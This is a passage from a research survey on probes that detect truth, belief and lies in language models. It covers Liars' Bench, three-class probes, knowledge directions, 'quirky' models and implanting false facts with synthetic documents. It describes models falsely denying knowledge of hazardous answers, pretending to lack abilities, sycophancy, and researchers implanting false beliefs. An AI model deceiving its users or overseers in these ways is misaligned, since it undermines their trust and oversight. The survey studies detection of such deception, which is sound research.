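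The probe was also trained on 2,000 labeled pairs, while the external scores used no training examples. Part of the gap could come from this training rather than from knowledge that the model's output doesn't reflect.

### Why probes and direct questions disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the probabilities the models gave to each answer when asked directly. It used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), school science questions (SciQ) and factual claims written by volunteers and paid workers (CREAK), each reduced to a choice between two answers.

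| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, asked directly | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, asked directly | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues found that the models rarely gave a wrong answer while representing the right one internally. They looked for questions where the probe was confidently right and the direct answer confidently wrong, and found a significant number only in CREAK, where the probes also made many errors.

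Most disagreements had other causes. Often the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe was unsure. The probes were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right, and slightly favouring the correct answer was enough to raise their accuracy. In other cases, the probe and the direct answer did well on different questions. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the direct answers contained some information that the probes lacked.

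Liu and colleagues also measured the advantage a probe gets from its training examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers became more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. This makes it more plausible that some of the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* would disappear if the external score had the same training as the probe. That may not hold, though, because Gekhman and colleagues used newer, instruction-following models and tested rankings of many answers instead of a choice between two.

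Filtering questions by a model's direct answers can be unreliable. On CREAK, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, even though a probe could recover the answer in 71.0% of cases. A filter based on GPT-J's answers would have kept and discarded facts almost at random. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format for each dataset and thought that a better one probably existed, especially for CREAK.

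### When the wording changes the answer

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge by averaging K over every way of asking the question, but its experiment used only one wording per question to limit computation. Haller and colleagues' results on exam questions suggest that wording also matters for probes, since questions that a model had answered correctly still became harder to classify when reworded.

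Unstable answers are especially troublesome in datasets of lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with the full background information, about 25% of the labels changed.

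Many of the problems were in the tests of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a model is unsure, its answer may change at random between attempts. About half of these changes might happen to move towards the user's opinion, and a rule that labels every such move as sycophantic will include them. Asking the neutral question several times would help, because it shows how often the answer changes without pressure from the user.

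### Liars' Bench and hazardous questions

Two of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench use WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model might withhold correct answers to these questions because those answers could help someone do harm.

In the first dataset, harm-pressure choice, the model selects an answer. The labels are based on the idea that a model may be lying if it answers correctly under several harmless wordings but incorrectly when the question suggests a harmful purpose. Using several harmless wordings tests the model's knowledge more strictly than a single neutral question would, but it relies on the answer key.

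Cooney and colleagues found many apparent errors in that key. They checked WMDP using a model trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. It flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate. The checking model's answer also differed from the marked answer for 13% of Llama-3.3-70B's honest samples and 34% of its lies.

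An error in the answer key can cause a true statement to be labeled as a lie. Suppose the key lists B but the correct answer is C. A model that answers C fails the knowledge check, so the question is excluded. The question stays in only if the model answers B, either because it shares the error or because it guessed. If the model then switches to C under pressure, the dataset labels its correct answer as a lie. The switch could still be a lie if the model believed B, but if it was unsure, it may only have changed its guess. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much these errors affect the results of lie detectors.

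In the second dataset, harm-pressure knowledge report, the model only has to say whether it knows the answer. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge (125 of 139 for Llama-3.3-70B). The label depends entirely on whether the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. The model wrote the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," in 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest replies. Kretschmar and colleagues found that a language model judge reading the transcript could not detect these lies.

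This dataset is a weaker test for a probe than it looks. The words of a single reply don't give away whether it is a lie, but across the dataset wording is a strong clue. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a detector that flags every denial of knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916, because most honest replies are not denials. Of the benchmark's own detectors, only a probe trained on Liars' Bench could find these lies, and it could have learned to do so largely from the wording. Another of the benchmark's probes, trained on statements produced under honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20, so it mostly ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

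Limiting the test to the identical sentences removes the difference in wording, but the questions still differ, since the lies follow questions whose answers the model knows and the honest denials follow questions whose answers it doesn't. A probe could separate the two by detecting how familiar the topic is or how easy the question is. Errors in the WMDP answer key could also affect this dataset, which draws on the same source, but Cooney and colleagues did not check its labels.

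### Facts the model gets wrong

Any filter that requires correct answers removes every fact the model gets wrong. In the statements that remain, truth and the model's belief are perfectly correlated, apart from any lucky guesses. In *Inside-Out*, the greedy answer was wrong on almost 80% of the test questions, so such a filter would discard all of those.

On some of the discarded questions, the model has a firm false belief, and these cases could separate truth from belief. On others it has no belief, or has the right information but doesn't produce it, as with the Volvo bus. To keep the false beliefs, a researcher could ask each question several times and select those that get the same wrong answer every time. The question about Australia's capital would then contribute "Sydney" as a statement the model believes and "Canberra" as one it doesn't, the reverse of their truth labels. The definition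 of belief in Liars' Bench would allow this.

Habitual guessing is a bigger problem for this method than for the original filter. In the four-option example, a model that always repeats the same guess would be consistently right on about 100 of the 400 questions it doesn't know and wrong on about 300, and each of those 300 would look like a false belief. Open questions with many possible answers would reduce the problem. Asking each question in different wordings would also help, as long as the model doesn't repeat its guess when the wording changes.

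### Does training on the model's own text help?

Probes for monitoring a model have to work on text the model writes, so it seems sensible to train them on such text. The model may be unlikely to write sentences from a researcher's template, and a probe trained on them could learn from features that never occur in the model's normal output. Al Zami and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues (2026) as finding that probes perform worse when trained on off-policy text, but other results are more mixed.

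Azaria and Mitchell had already tested their classifier on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b, which three people had fact-checked. At layer 28, its accuracy was 64%, almost the same as the 65% it averaged on researchers' sentences about new topics. Layer 20 had worked best for the researchers' sentences, with 71% accuracy, but it was less accurate than layer 28 on the generated statements, at 60%. Raising the threshold for calling a statement true from 0.5 to about 0.88 improved accuracy at layer 28 to 71%, so the classifier had been labeling too many generated statements true.

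Servedio and colleagues used the model's own answers for both training and testing. They asked Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This selection gave them both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as in *Inside-Out*. They assumed that a model that always got a question wrong lacked the knowledge, while one that sometimes got it right had the knowledge but tended to make errors. The classifiers averaged only 55% to 59% accuracy on questions from quiz websites left out of the training, and adjusting the threshold did not help. Results on two other sets of questions were similar.

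These low scores are weak evidence against on-policy training. The selection rule favours questions on which the model is least certain, so the model may have had no clear belief for a classifier to find. Gekhman and colleagues instead trained only on questions where the model's greedy answer was correct. Their probe worked much better, though they measured how well it ranked answers to the same question. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of questions.

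Hopkins and colleagues tested whether lie detectors fail because they learn from off-policy text. They fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to report whether a transcript contained a lie, using lies the models themselves had told. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the original model. The detectors transferred best between similar settings, such as two in which a model pretended to lack an ability. These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than linear probes. The experiment also had no matching group trained on off-policy lies, so it can't rule out that on-policy text helps somewhat. It does show that on-policy text is not enough to prevent a detector from learning the surface features of its training set.

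Cooney and colleagues come closer to comparing linear probes. They trained one type of probe on fixed sentences from the True-False dataset, placed after honest or deceptive instructions. For the second type, they had each model tell the truth or lie about which country a famous city is in, then asked it whether it had lied. They used only cities that the model placed correctly under a neutral prompt, and trained the probe on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. On Varied Deception, the median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for probes trained on the fixed sentences and 0.82 for those trained on the model's own answers.

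In a test where a system prompt told the model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the probe trained on fixed sentences. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, both probes had an AUROC of 0.75. The follow-up question could explain the second probe's advantage on the gender test, because it prompts the model to assess its previous answer just before the probe is applied. To isolate the effect of using text the model wrote itself, a researcher would have to train both probes on the same facts, with the same follow-up question, and change only who wrote the answers.

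## Invented entities and unanswerable questions

Filtering questions by a model's answers discards whatever the model doesn't know. Two recent designs instead train probes on such material. One adds statements about invented cities, medicines and words, and the other compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer.

### Three rejected assumptions

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third class, "neither", to Marks and Tegmark's two-class design because they reject three assumptions behind earlier probes.

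Many probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. But a model that was never trained on text about a place has little support for any claim about where it is, and a two-class probe still labels the claim true or false. Researchers also tend to assume that truth labels match what the model has learned. Most probes use only the last token, although the information could be clearest elsewhere in the statement.

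Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three cases. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability at or above a threshold, and false if the probability of its negation reaches a second threshold. It is "neither" if both probabilities fall short. With both thresholds at 0.8, for example, a statement with a probability of 0.6 and its negation, at 0.4, would both be "neither".

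### Statements about invented things

| Domain | Source of the facts | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" |
| Medical indications | DrugBank | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" |

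About half of the statements in each class are negated. For the third class, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a program that generates new names from the letter patterns of real ones. They removed names that appeared in databases or web searches, then paired the remaining names with each other.

This construction takes the place of a knowledge check, since a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about Staakess. The paper's main text describes no such check for the true and false statements. One statement labeled true is "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors", which a model with 3 billion parameters may well not know. If it doesn't, the statement is "neither" for that model by the paper's definition, but the label still trains the probe to call it true. The third class therefore only partly solves the problem of labels that don't match the model's knowledge.

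### How the three-way probe works

The new probe is called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement. Only the statement as a whole has a label, so the training procedure also has to find the tokens that matter. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, the words before "Latvia" don't yet make a claim. Training has three steps:

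1. A linear classifier learns to separate statements of one class from all others, using the tokens that distinguish them best.
2. The highest-scoring tokens get a positive label, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label.
3. A second linear classifier learns to separate the positive tokens from the negative ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for "true", "false" and "neither", then combine the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

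The probe can also abstain when it is uncertain, using a method called conformal prediction. The researcher holds back some labeled statements, measures how poorly the probe's output fits each correct label, and sets a cutoff that includes the correct label for, say, 90% of them. Each new statement then gets every label that passes the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is a probability of 0.3. A statement with probabilities of 0.90 for "true", 0.06 for "false" and 0.04 for "neither" gets only the label "true". One with 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 gets both "true" and "neither", so the result is inconclusive. With a stricter cutoff, a statement might get no label, which would suggest it is unlike all three classes.

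The probe labels statements "neither" when they resemble those about invented things, but it abstains when it can't assign a single label.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of predicted labels includes the correct one at least 90% of the time, as long as new statements come from the same population as the held-back ones. The correct label here is the one the researcher assigned, so if the researcher's labels don't match what the model knows, the probe can be perfectly calibrated and still mismeasure the model's confidence.

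### What the third class improved

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared sAwMIL with direct questions, three probes trained only on true and false statements, and an ordinary three-class linear classifier on the last token. They let the two-class probes abstain and counted each abstention as "neither".

The two-class probes often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. Abstention didn't solve this, because it only helps when a statement falls near the boundary or outside the usual range. When the models were asked directly instead, they tended to overuse one answer. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often.

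Both three-class probes did much better. On the last token, the ordinary classifier did about as well as sAwMIL in its training domain, so much of the improvement seems to come from adding the third class to the training set. sAwMIL did better than the ordinary classifier when the probes scored every token in a statement, and when they were applied to another domain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the models use the probe directions by shifting the activation just before the final part of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They compared the change in the log-probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.155 for the difference of means. They tested only truth directions, so the results don't show whether the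 models use what the "neither" classifier detects.

### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions for "true" and "false". Exact opposites would have a cosine similarity of −1. The measured similarity was less negative, and the two directions found by sAwMIL were less opposed than those found by the ordinary classifier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites.

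This conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine alone, because each classifier also has to exclude the statements about invented things. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here. With equal numbers of each kind, the difference of means gives these directions:

true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1)

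false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1)

Their cosine similarity is (−2.25 + 1)/3.25, or about −0.38. A support vector machine, the type of classifier used in sAwMIL, would give −0.6 on the same points. A third class that lies off the truth axis is therefore enough to produce directions that aren't opposite. The result suggests that the invented statements differ from the others in some way off the truth axis, but it doesn't show how.

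### Missing knowledge or odd names?

Every "neither" statement contains two invented names, and no true or false statement contains any. A probe could therefore fit the labels by detecting unfamiliar names, without detecting whether the model can judge the claim. Such a probe would also transfer from statements about cities to statements about medicines, because the invented names are unfamiliar in both.

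Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the invented statements as proxies for missing knowledge and say that researchers still need to validate them. They suggest more natural examples, such as facts that became known only after the model was trained.

Two features of the design make it less likely that the classifier simply reacts to every odd name. The invented names copy the letter patterns of real ones, so unusual spelling is unlikely to explain everything. The second training step also labels the tokens of "Staakess" negative, because they come too early in the sentence, and allows a positive label only for "Marbate". A classifier that reacted to every odd name would get "Staakess" wrong. The classifier could still be reacting to an odd name at the end of a sentence, or to the second odd name in a row.

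The label is also questionable. A model might reasonably treat "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false, because there is no country called Marbate. A better test would use real but obscure cities that the model fails to locate when asked.

### Changing the labels

Fictional places are another way to separate familiarity from real-world truth. Many models have probably learned that Bikini Bottom, the home of a cartoon character, is in the Pacific Ocean, although no such town exists. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added fictional cities, medicines and words to the three datasets. It also used a second set of invented names, such as "Eustapor", generated with the letter patterns of the fictional ones. The current version covers 21 models, and an earlier one, titled *Representational Stability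 of Truth*, covered 16.

Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one group of "neither" statements to the "true" side and trained the probe again. The retraction rate is the share of held-out true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before)

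With this procedure, median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. Invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as fictional ones, but the order varied between domains and the differences were small.

The probe direction can turn a lot even when the retraction rate is low. In the two-dimensional example above, the direction for true statements against the rest is (1.5, −1). Moving the invented statements to the "true" side changes the direction to (0.5, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1.5, 1), a turn of about 67 degrees. But true statements still score 1.5 and false ones −1.5, so with a threshold of zero the retraction rate is zero.

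The choice of probe also matters. In the earlier version of the paper, the difference-of-means probe rotated almost 90 degrees for some models, whichever group changed labels. Its classifications changed most often when the fictional statements were relabeled, whereas sAwMIL's boundary responded most clearly to relabeling the statements about invented entities. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference-of-means probe's behavior to its dependence on group averages. In 14 of the 16 models, the activations for fictional statements lay well apart from those for true and false statements, so relabeling them would move the averages a long way. Because the model's weights stay the same throughout, the test measures how stable a probe is under new labels, and only indirectly how stable the model's beliefs are.

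Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They placed 100 statements from one group at the start of the prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The median retraction rates were much higher than for the probes:

| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, letter patterns of fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
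| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented names with the same letter patterns as the fictional names caused about twice as many retractions as the fictional names did. This is evidence that familiarity matters beyond spelling, at least for the models' answers. But a hundred statements about nonexistent places may also prime a model for nonsense, so that it answers "neither" more often without any change in which statements it represents as true. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe familiarity directly or separate it from everything correlated with it.

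Nobody checked whether the models knew the statements, and the models may never have had a firm belief about some of those that lost their "true" verdict. These included statements about rare concepts such as "ptomaine" in 15 of the 21 models, and statements with ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, in 10.

A later paper by some of the same researchers makes a stronger claim about the three classes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. They measure the stability of a belief P by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the probe doesn't class as false:

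stability of P = (statements x for which the probability of P given x stays above the belief threshold) / (all such statements x)

The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as beliefs. Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines.

They then compared beliefs that the probe gave similar probabilities, and challenged the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and domain. This links the probe's output to the models' behavior, which accuracy on labeled statements can't do. It supports reading "true" as belief more than it supports reading "neither" as suspended belief, because the challenges concerned statements the probe had classed as believed.

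### The same denial after two kinds of question

*The Geometry of Lies* uses a method that needs no invented names. Al Zami and colleagues wanted to detect the false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, many of which are worded exactly like honest ones.

Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 general questions that a large model should be able to answer, and 60 about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. Each question had four options and asked the model only to report whether it knew the answer. They then ran each question with two prefilled replies, "I do not know the answer." and "I don't know the answer to the question." This gave 240 activations, each averaged over the tokens of the reply.

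They used the difference of means as the probe direction:

w = mean(reply after a known question) − mean(reply after an unknowable question)

Both groups contain the same two replies equally often, so a probe can't separate the groups by the words of the reply. The activations can still differ because the model has already processed the question. A high score should indicate that the model has an answer and that its denial is therefore false.

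Before building the direction, Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on the 70 candidate questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They also checked the known questions for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma against each model's own answers, but they report a count only for Llama. The unanswerable questions need no comparable check, although a model could still encode false information about them.

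### Identical lies and honest denials

The main test used only replies with the same wording. Al Zami and colleagues compared the direction's AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions. The table gives the value that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

| Model | Lies | Honest denials | AUROC, knowledge direction | Upper limit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
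| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 | 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 | 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral. The result for Qwen is marginal because its 95% interval (0.545 to 0.655) includes the random limit. The direction failed on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few to be conclusive, and the Gemma replies share only their opening sentence.

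The limits for random directions are high. Lies and honest denials follow different questions, and the differences between those questions seem to affect the activations so widely that even some random directions separate the two. An AUROC of 0.73 on Llama would therefore not be evidence that a probe detects knowledge.

A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.779 on the same Llama replies, which is too close to the knowledge direction's 0.793 to show a difference. On Mistral, the knowledge direction scored 0.073 higher than the probe. So the special questions clearly helped on only one of the two models where the direction worked well.

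Outside this test, the wording of the reply had a large effect. On all of Llama's answers in the dataset, including claims to know, the direction had an AUROC of 0.865. When Al Zami and colleagues removed the component of the direction that separates denials from assertions, the AUROC fell to 0.349. On the identical replies, the same change barely affected the AUROC (0.792), so they count only the tests with controlled wording as evidence about knowledge.

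They also tried the method on models trained to know the user's gender but deny knowing it. The AUROC was 0.861 on Llama, slightly above the random limit of 0.824, and 0.440 on Mistral, far below the limit of 0.765.

### What still differs between the questions

The scripted replies control the wording of the answers but not the questions. A text classifier could distinguish the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. The direction could therefore reflect topic or style, such as the difference between general knowledge and small local details.

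Al Zami and colleagues had Claude write a second set of questions in matched pairs, which reduced the figure to 86%. The new direction was nearly the same as the old one (cosine similarity 0.99) and scored 0.796 on Llama's identical replies. If the direction mainly followed the topic differences that the matching removed, it should have changed more. But an accuracy of 86% means the groups still differ substantially, and both sets could share the same writing habits. Al Zami and colleagues also note that they tested both directions on the same replies, so the second score isn't independent evidence.

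Reducing the classifier's accuracy to chance may be impossible. A person can often tell from a question's text alone that nobody could know the answer, so the classifier may partly detect the intended property.

The test questions also differ from the training questions in that they have answers, even when the model honestly denies knowing them in Liars' Bench, whereas nobody knows the answers to the unknowable questions used in training. The success on Llama and Mistral therefore suggests that the direction detects something broader than whether a question can be answered at all. That could be the model's knowledge, or how familiar or difficult the topic is.

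In a small experiment, Al Zami and colleagues found some evidence, which they call only suggestive, that Llama uses the direction. When they subtracted the direction from the model's activations, the share of questions on which it denied knowledge rose from 0.05 to 0.70. Random shifts of the same size raised the share by at most 0.10. The model still gave the answers when asked for them, so the subtraction changed its reports of knowledge without removing the knowledge. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and the shifts did not affect general-knowledge questions.

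Researchers could control for a question's topic and wording by teaching a model the answer and comparing its activations on the question before and after the training. However, the training could also change other things in the model.

### Truth, familiarity or having an answer

The five examples in the table show how the possible targets of these probes can differ. The last example is made up for illustration, and the entries hold for a model that knows the real cities and the cartoon.

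| Statement | True in the world? | Are the names familiar? | Does the model have an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate | No such places | No | No |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | Only in the cartoon | Yes | Yes |
| A certain bakery in Lyon sold 41 loaves on 3 March 1911 | Nobody knows | Yes | No |

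The three-way probe is trained on statements like the first three. The first two differ in truth but are about equally familiar, so there is about as much reason to think the probe's "true" and "false" classes detect truth as there is for a two-class probe. There is less reason to think its "neither" class detects unknown answers, because unfamiliar names and missing answers always occur together in the training set and the class could be detecting either. Statements like the one about the bakery would separate the two, because they have familiar names but no known answer.

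The knowledge direction is already based on a comparison of this kind, so unfamiliar names are a less likely explanation for it. But in its training set, "I do not know the answer" is false after every known question and true after every unknowable one. Having an answer is therefore confounded with making a false statement, and the direction could reflect either. A researcher could separate them by also scripting the reply "I know the answer" after the same questions. A detector of false statements would then score the unknowable questions higher, while a detector of having an answer would still score the known ones higher.

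## Models trained to hold a belief chosen by the researcher

Checking what a model knows limits researchers to the beliefs it happened to acquire. They can instead train a model to hold a belief they choose, then test a probe on it. This lets them create cases in which truth, belief and output differ, which ordinary facts rarely provide. But they still have to show that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of giving certain answers.

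### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

An early version of this idea leaves the model's knowledge in place but trains it to give answers that contradict that knowledge in some contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it named "Bob". They fine-tuned eight open models, with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

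Bob's errors follow rules that resemble plausible mistakes. In addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he marks "37 + 15 = 62" as true and "37 + 15 = 52" as false. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city.

Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on prompts with one character and tested them on prompts with the other. They ranked the questions by difficulty, labeling the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". For sums, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number.

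| Training examples | Test examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | Does the probe follow the correct answer or the model's output? |
| Bob | Alice | Does the same hold in the other direction? |
| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | Does the probe work on harder questions? |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | Does it work when the questions are harder and the output is wrong? |

The last test simulates a situation in which a supervisor can check only easy answers but needs to know whether a model's hard answers are true. In Alice's examples, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. Jayabahu's ally trials have the same confound, and Bob's examples correspond to the rival trials.

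Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts and scored against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. In the hardest test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when it didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

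These figures come from middle layers. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's wrong output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe, tested on the kind of data it was trained on, did nearly as well as at its best layer. Jayabahu's inverted scores on Gemma came from the final layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

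The average includes some datasets where the method of installing errors failed. For capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because the models had barely learned to give Bob's answers. The gap is so small that an AUROC of about 0.85 gives a recovery of −103%, so a low recovery there is weak evidence about the probe.

The wording of the questions mattered too. On Mistral 7B, average recovery across the probing methods fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers replaced a single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten. It rose back to 61% when every template ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. CCS, which trains without labels, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy examples but only 15% when trained on all examples. This is discouraging because the main attraction of CCS is that it can use questions nobody can label.

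Alice's answer is always the correct one in these datasets, so a probe that detects what Alice would say, even when the prompt names Bob, could also explain the main result. Some prompts ask "Does Bob think that...?", and Bob's wrong answer is then arguably an accurate report of his opinion. Probes trained on Bob's labels also failed to follow the model's output in Alice's contexts, which would fit a model that works out both characters' answers and then selects one. Under either explanation, the activations contain the correct answer while the model gives a wrong one, but this doesn't make the wrong answer a lie.

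### Implanting false facts

Quirky models change what a model says about facts it may already know. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change the beliefs themselves. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible they were beforehand:

| Category | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
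| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then tried three ways of making the model accept it:

- Prompting puts the false information in the system prompt. A language model wrote 20 persuasive versions for each fact, and Slocum and colleagues kept the most effective one.
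- Model editing changes selected weights so that the model connects a subject with a new object, such as cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F. They split each description into single-sentence claims for this purpose.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

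To study how the model represented the implanted facts, the researchers trained logistic regression probes at layer 35 on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from DBpedia14, a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories. *How well do truth probes generalise* had earlier compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and found that the best was trained on this dataset. On average, it achieved 92.8% of the accuracy that probes could reach when trained directly on each test dataset.

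Slocum and colleagues gave the probe two answers to each question about an implanted fact, one matching the false version and the other matching the real version. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. Prompting and synthetic documents both achieved this for most facts, apart from the egregious ones. Model editing did poorly throughout the study, often changing one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

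Yet the prompted and document-trained models behaved very differently when challenged. One implanted falsehood was that Kansas voters had passed a constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022, when they had rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told both models that they had recently learned something false and should answer according to what they really believed. The prompted model then correctly said that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. For most facts, document-trained models also kept their false beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model, while prompted models often abandoned them.

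Even document training did not always produce a stable belief. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### A stricter probe

A probe trained on ordinary facts can classify an implanted falsehood as true even when another direction in the activations still distinguishes it from true statements. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, labeled by whether they were actually true, and tested it on the remaining one.

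This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events, but only when they were implanted with synthetic documents. The misses on later events are less significant than they look because the original model had little belief to overturn. It had no information against these claims and often treated them as plausible.

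Without the implanted true facts, a probe could separate implanted falsehoods from ordinary facts by detecting that the model had learned the falsehoods recently or from synthetic text. When Slocum and colleagues removed this control, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events.

The control doesn't remove every difference. An analysis of a similar probe found that its direction partly followed features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe could have relied on how the documents presented the false facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can distinguish it from ordinary knowledge.

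### Can a truth probe certify a new belief?

Using the standard probe as evidence that an implant worked is circular. In the probe's training questions, truth, belief and the answer the model would give nearly always agree, so the probe could be detecting any of them. If the probe labels an implanted falsehood "true", a researcher can conclude that the model believes it only if they already know that the probe detects belief. The best way to find out would be to test the probe on false statements that the model is known to believe, which is what the implant was supposed to provide.

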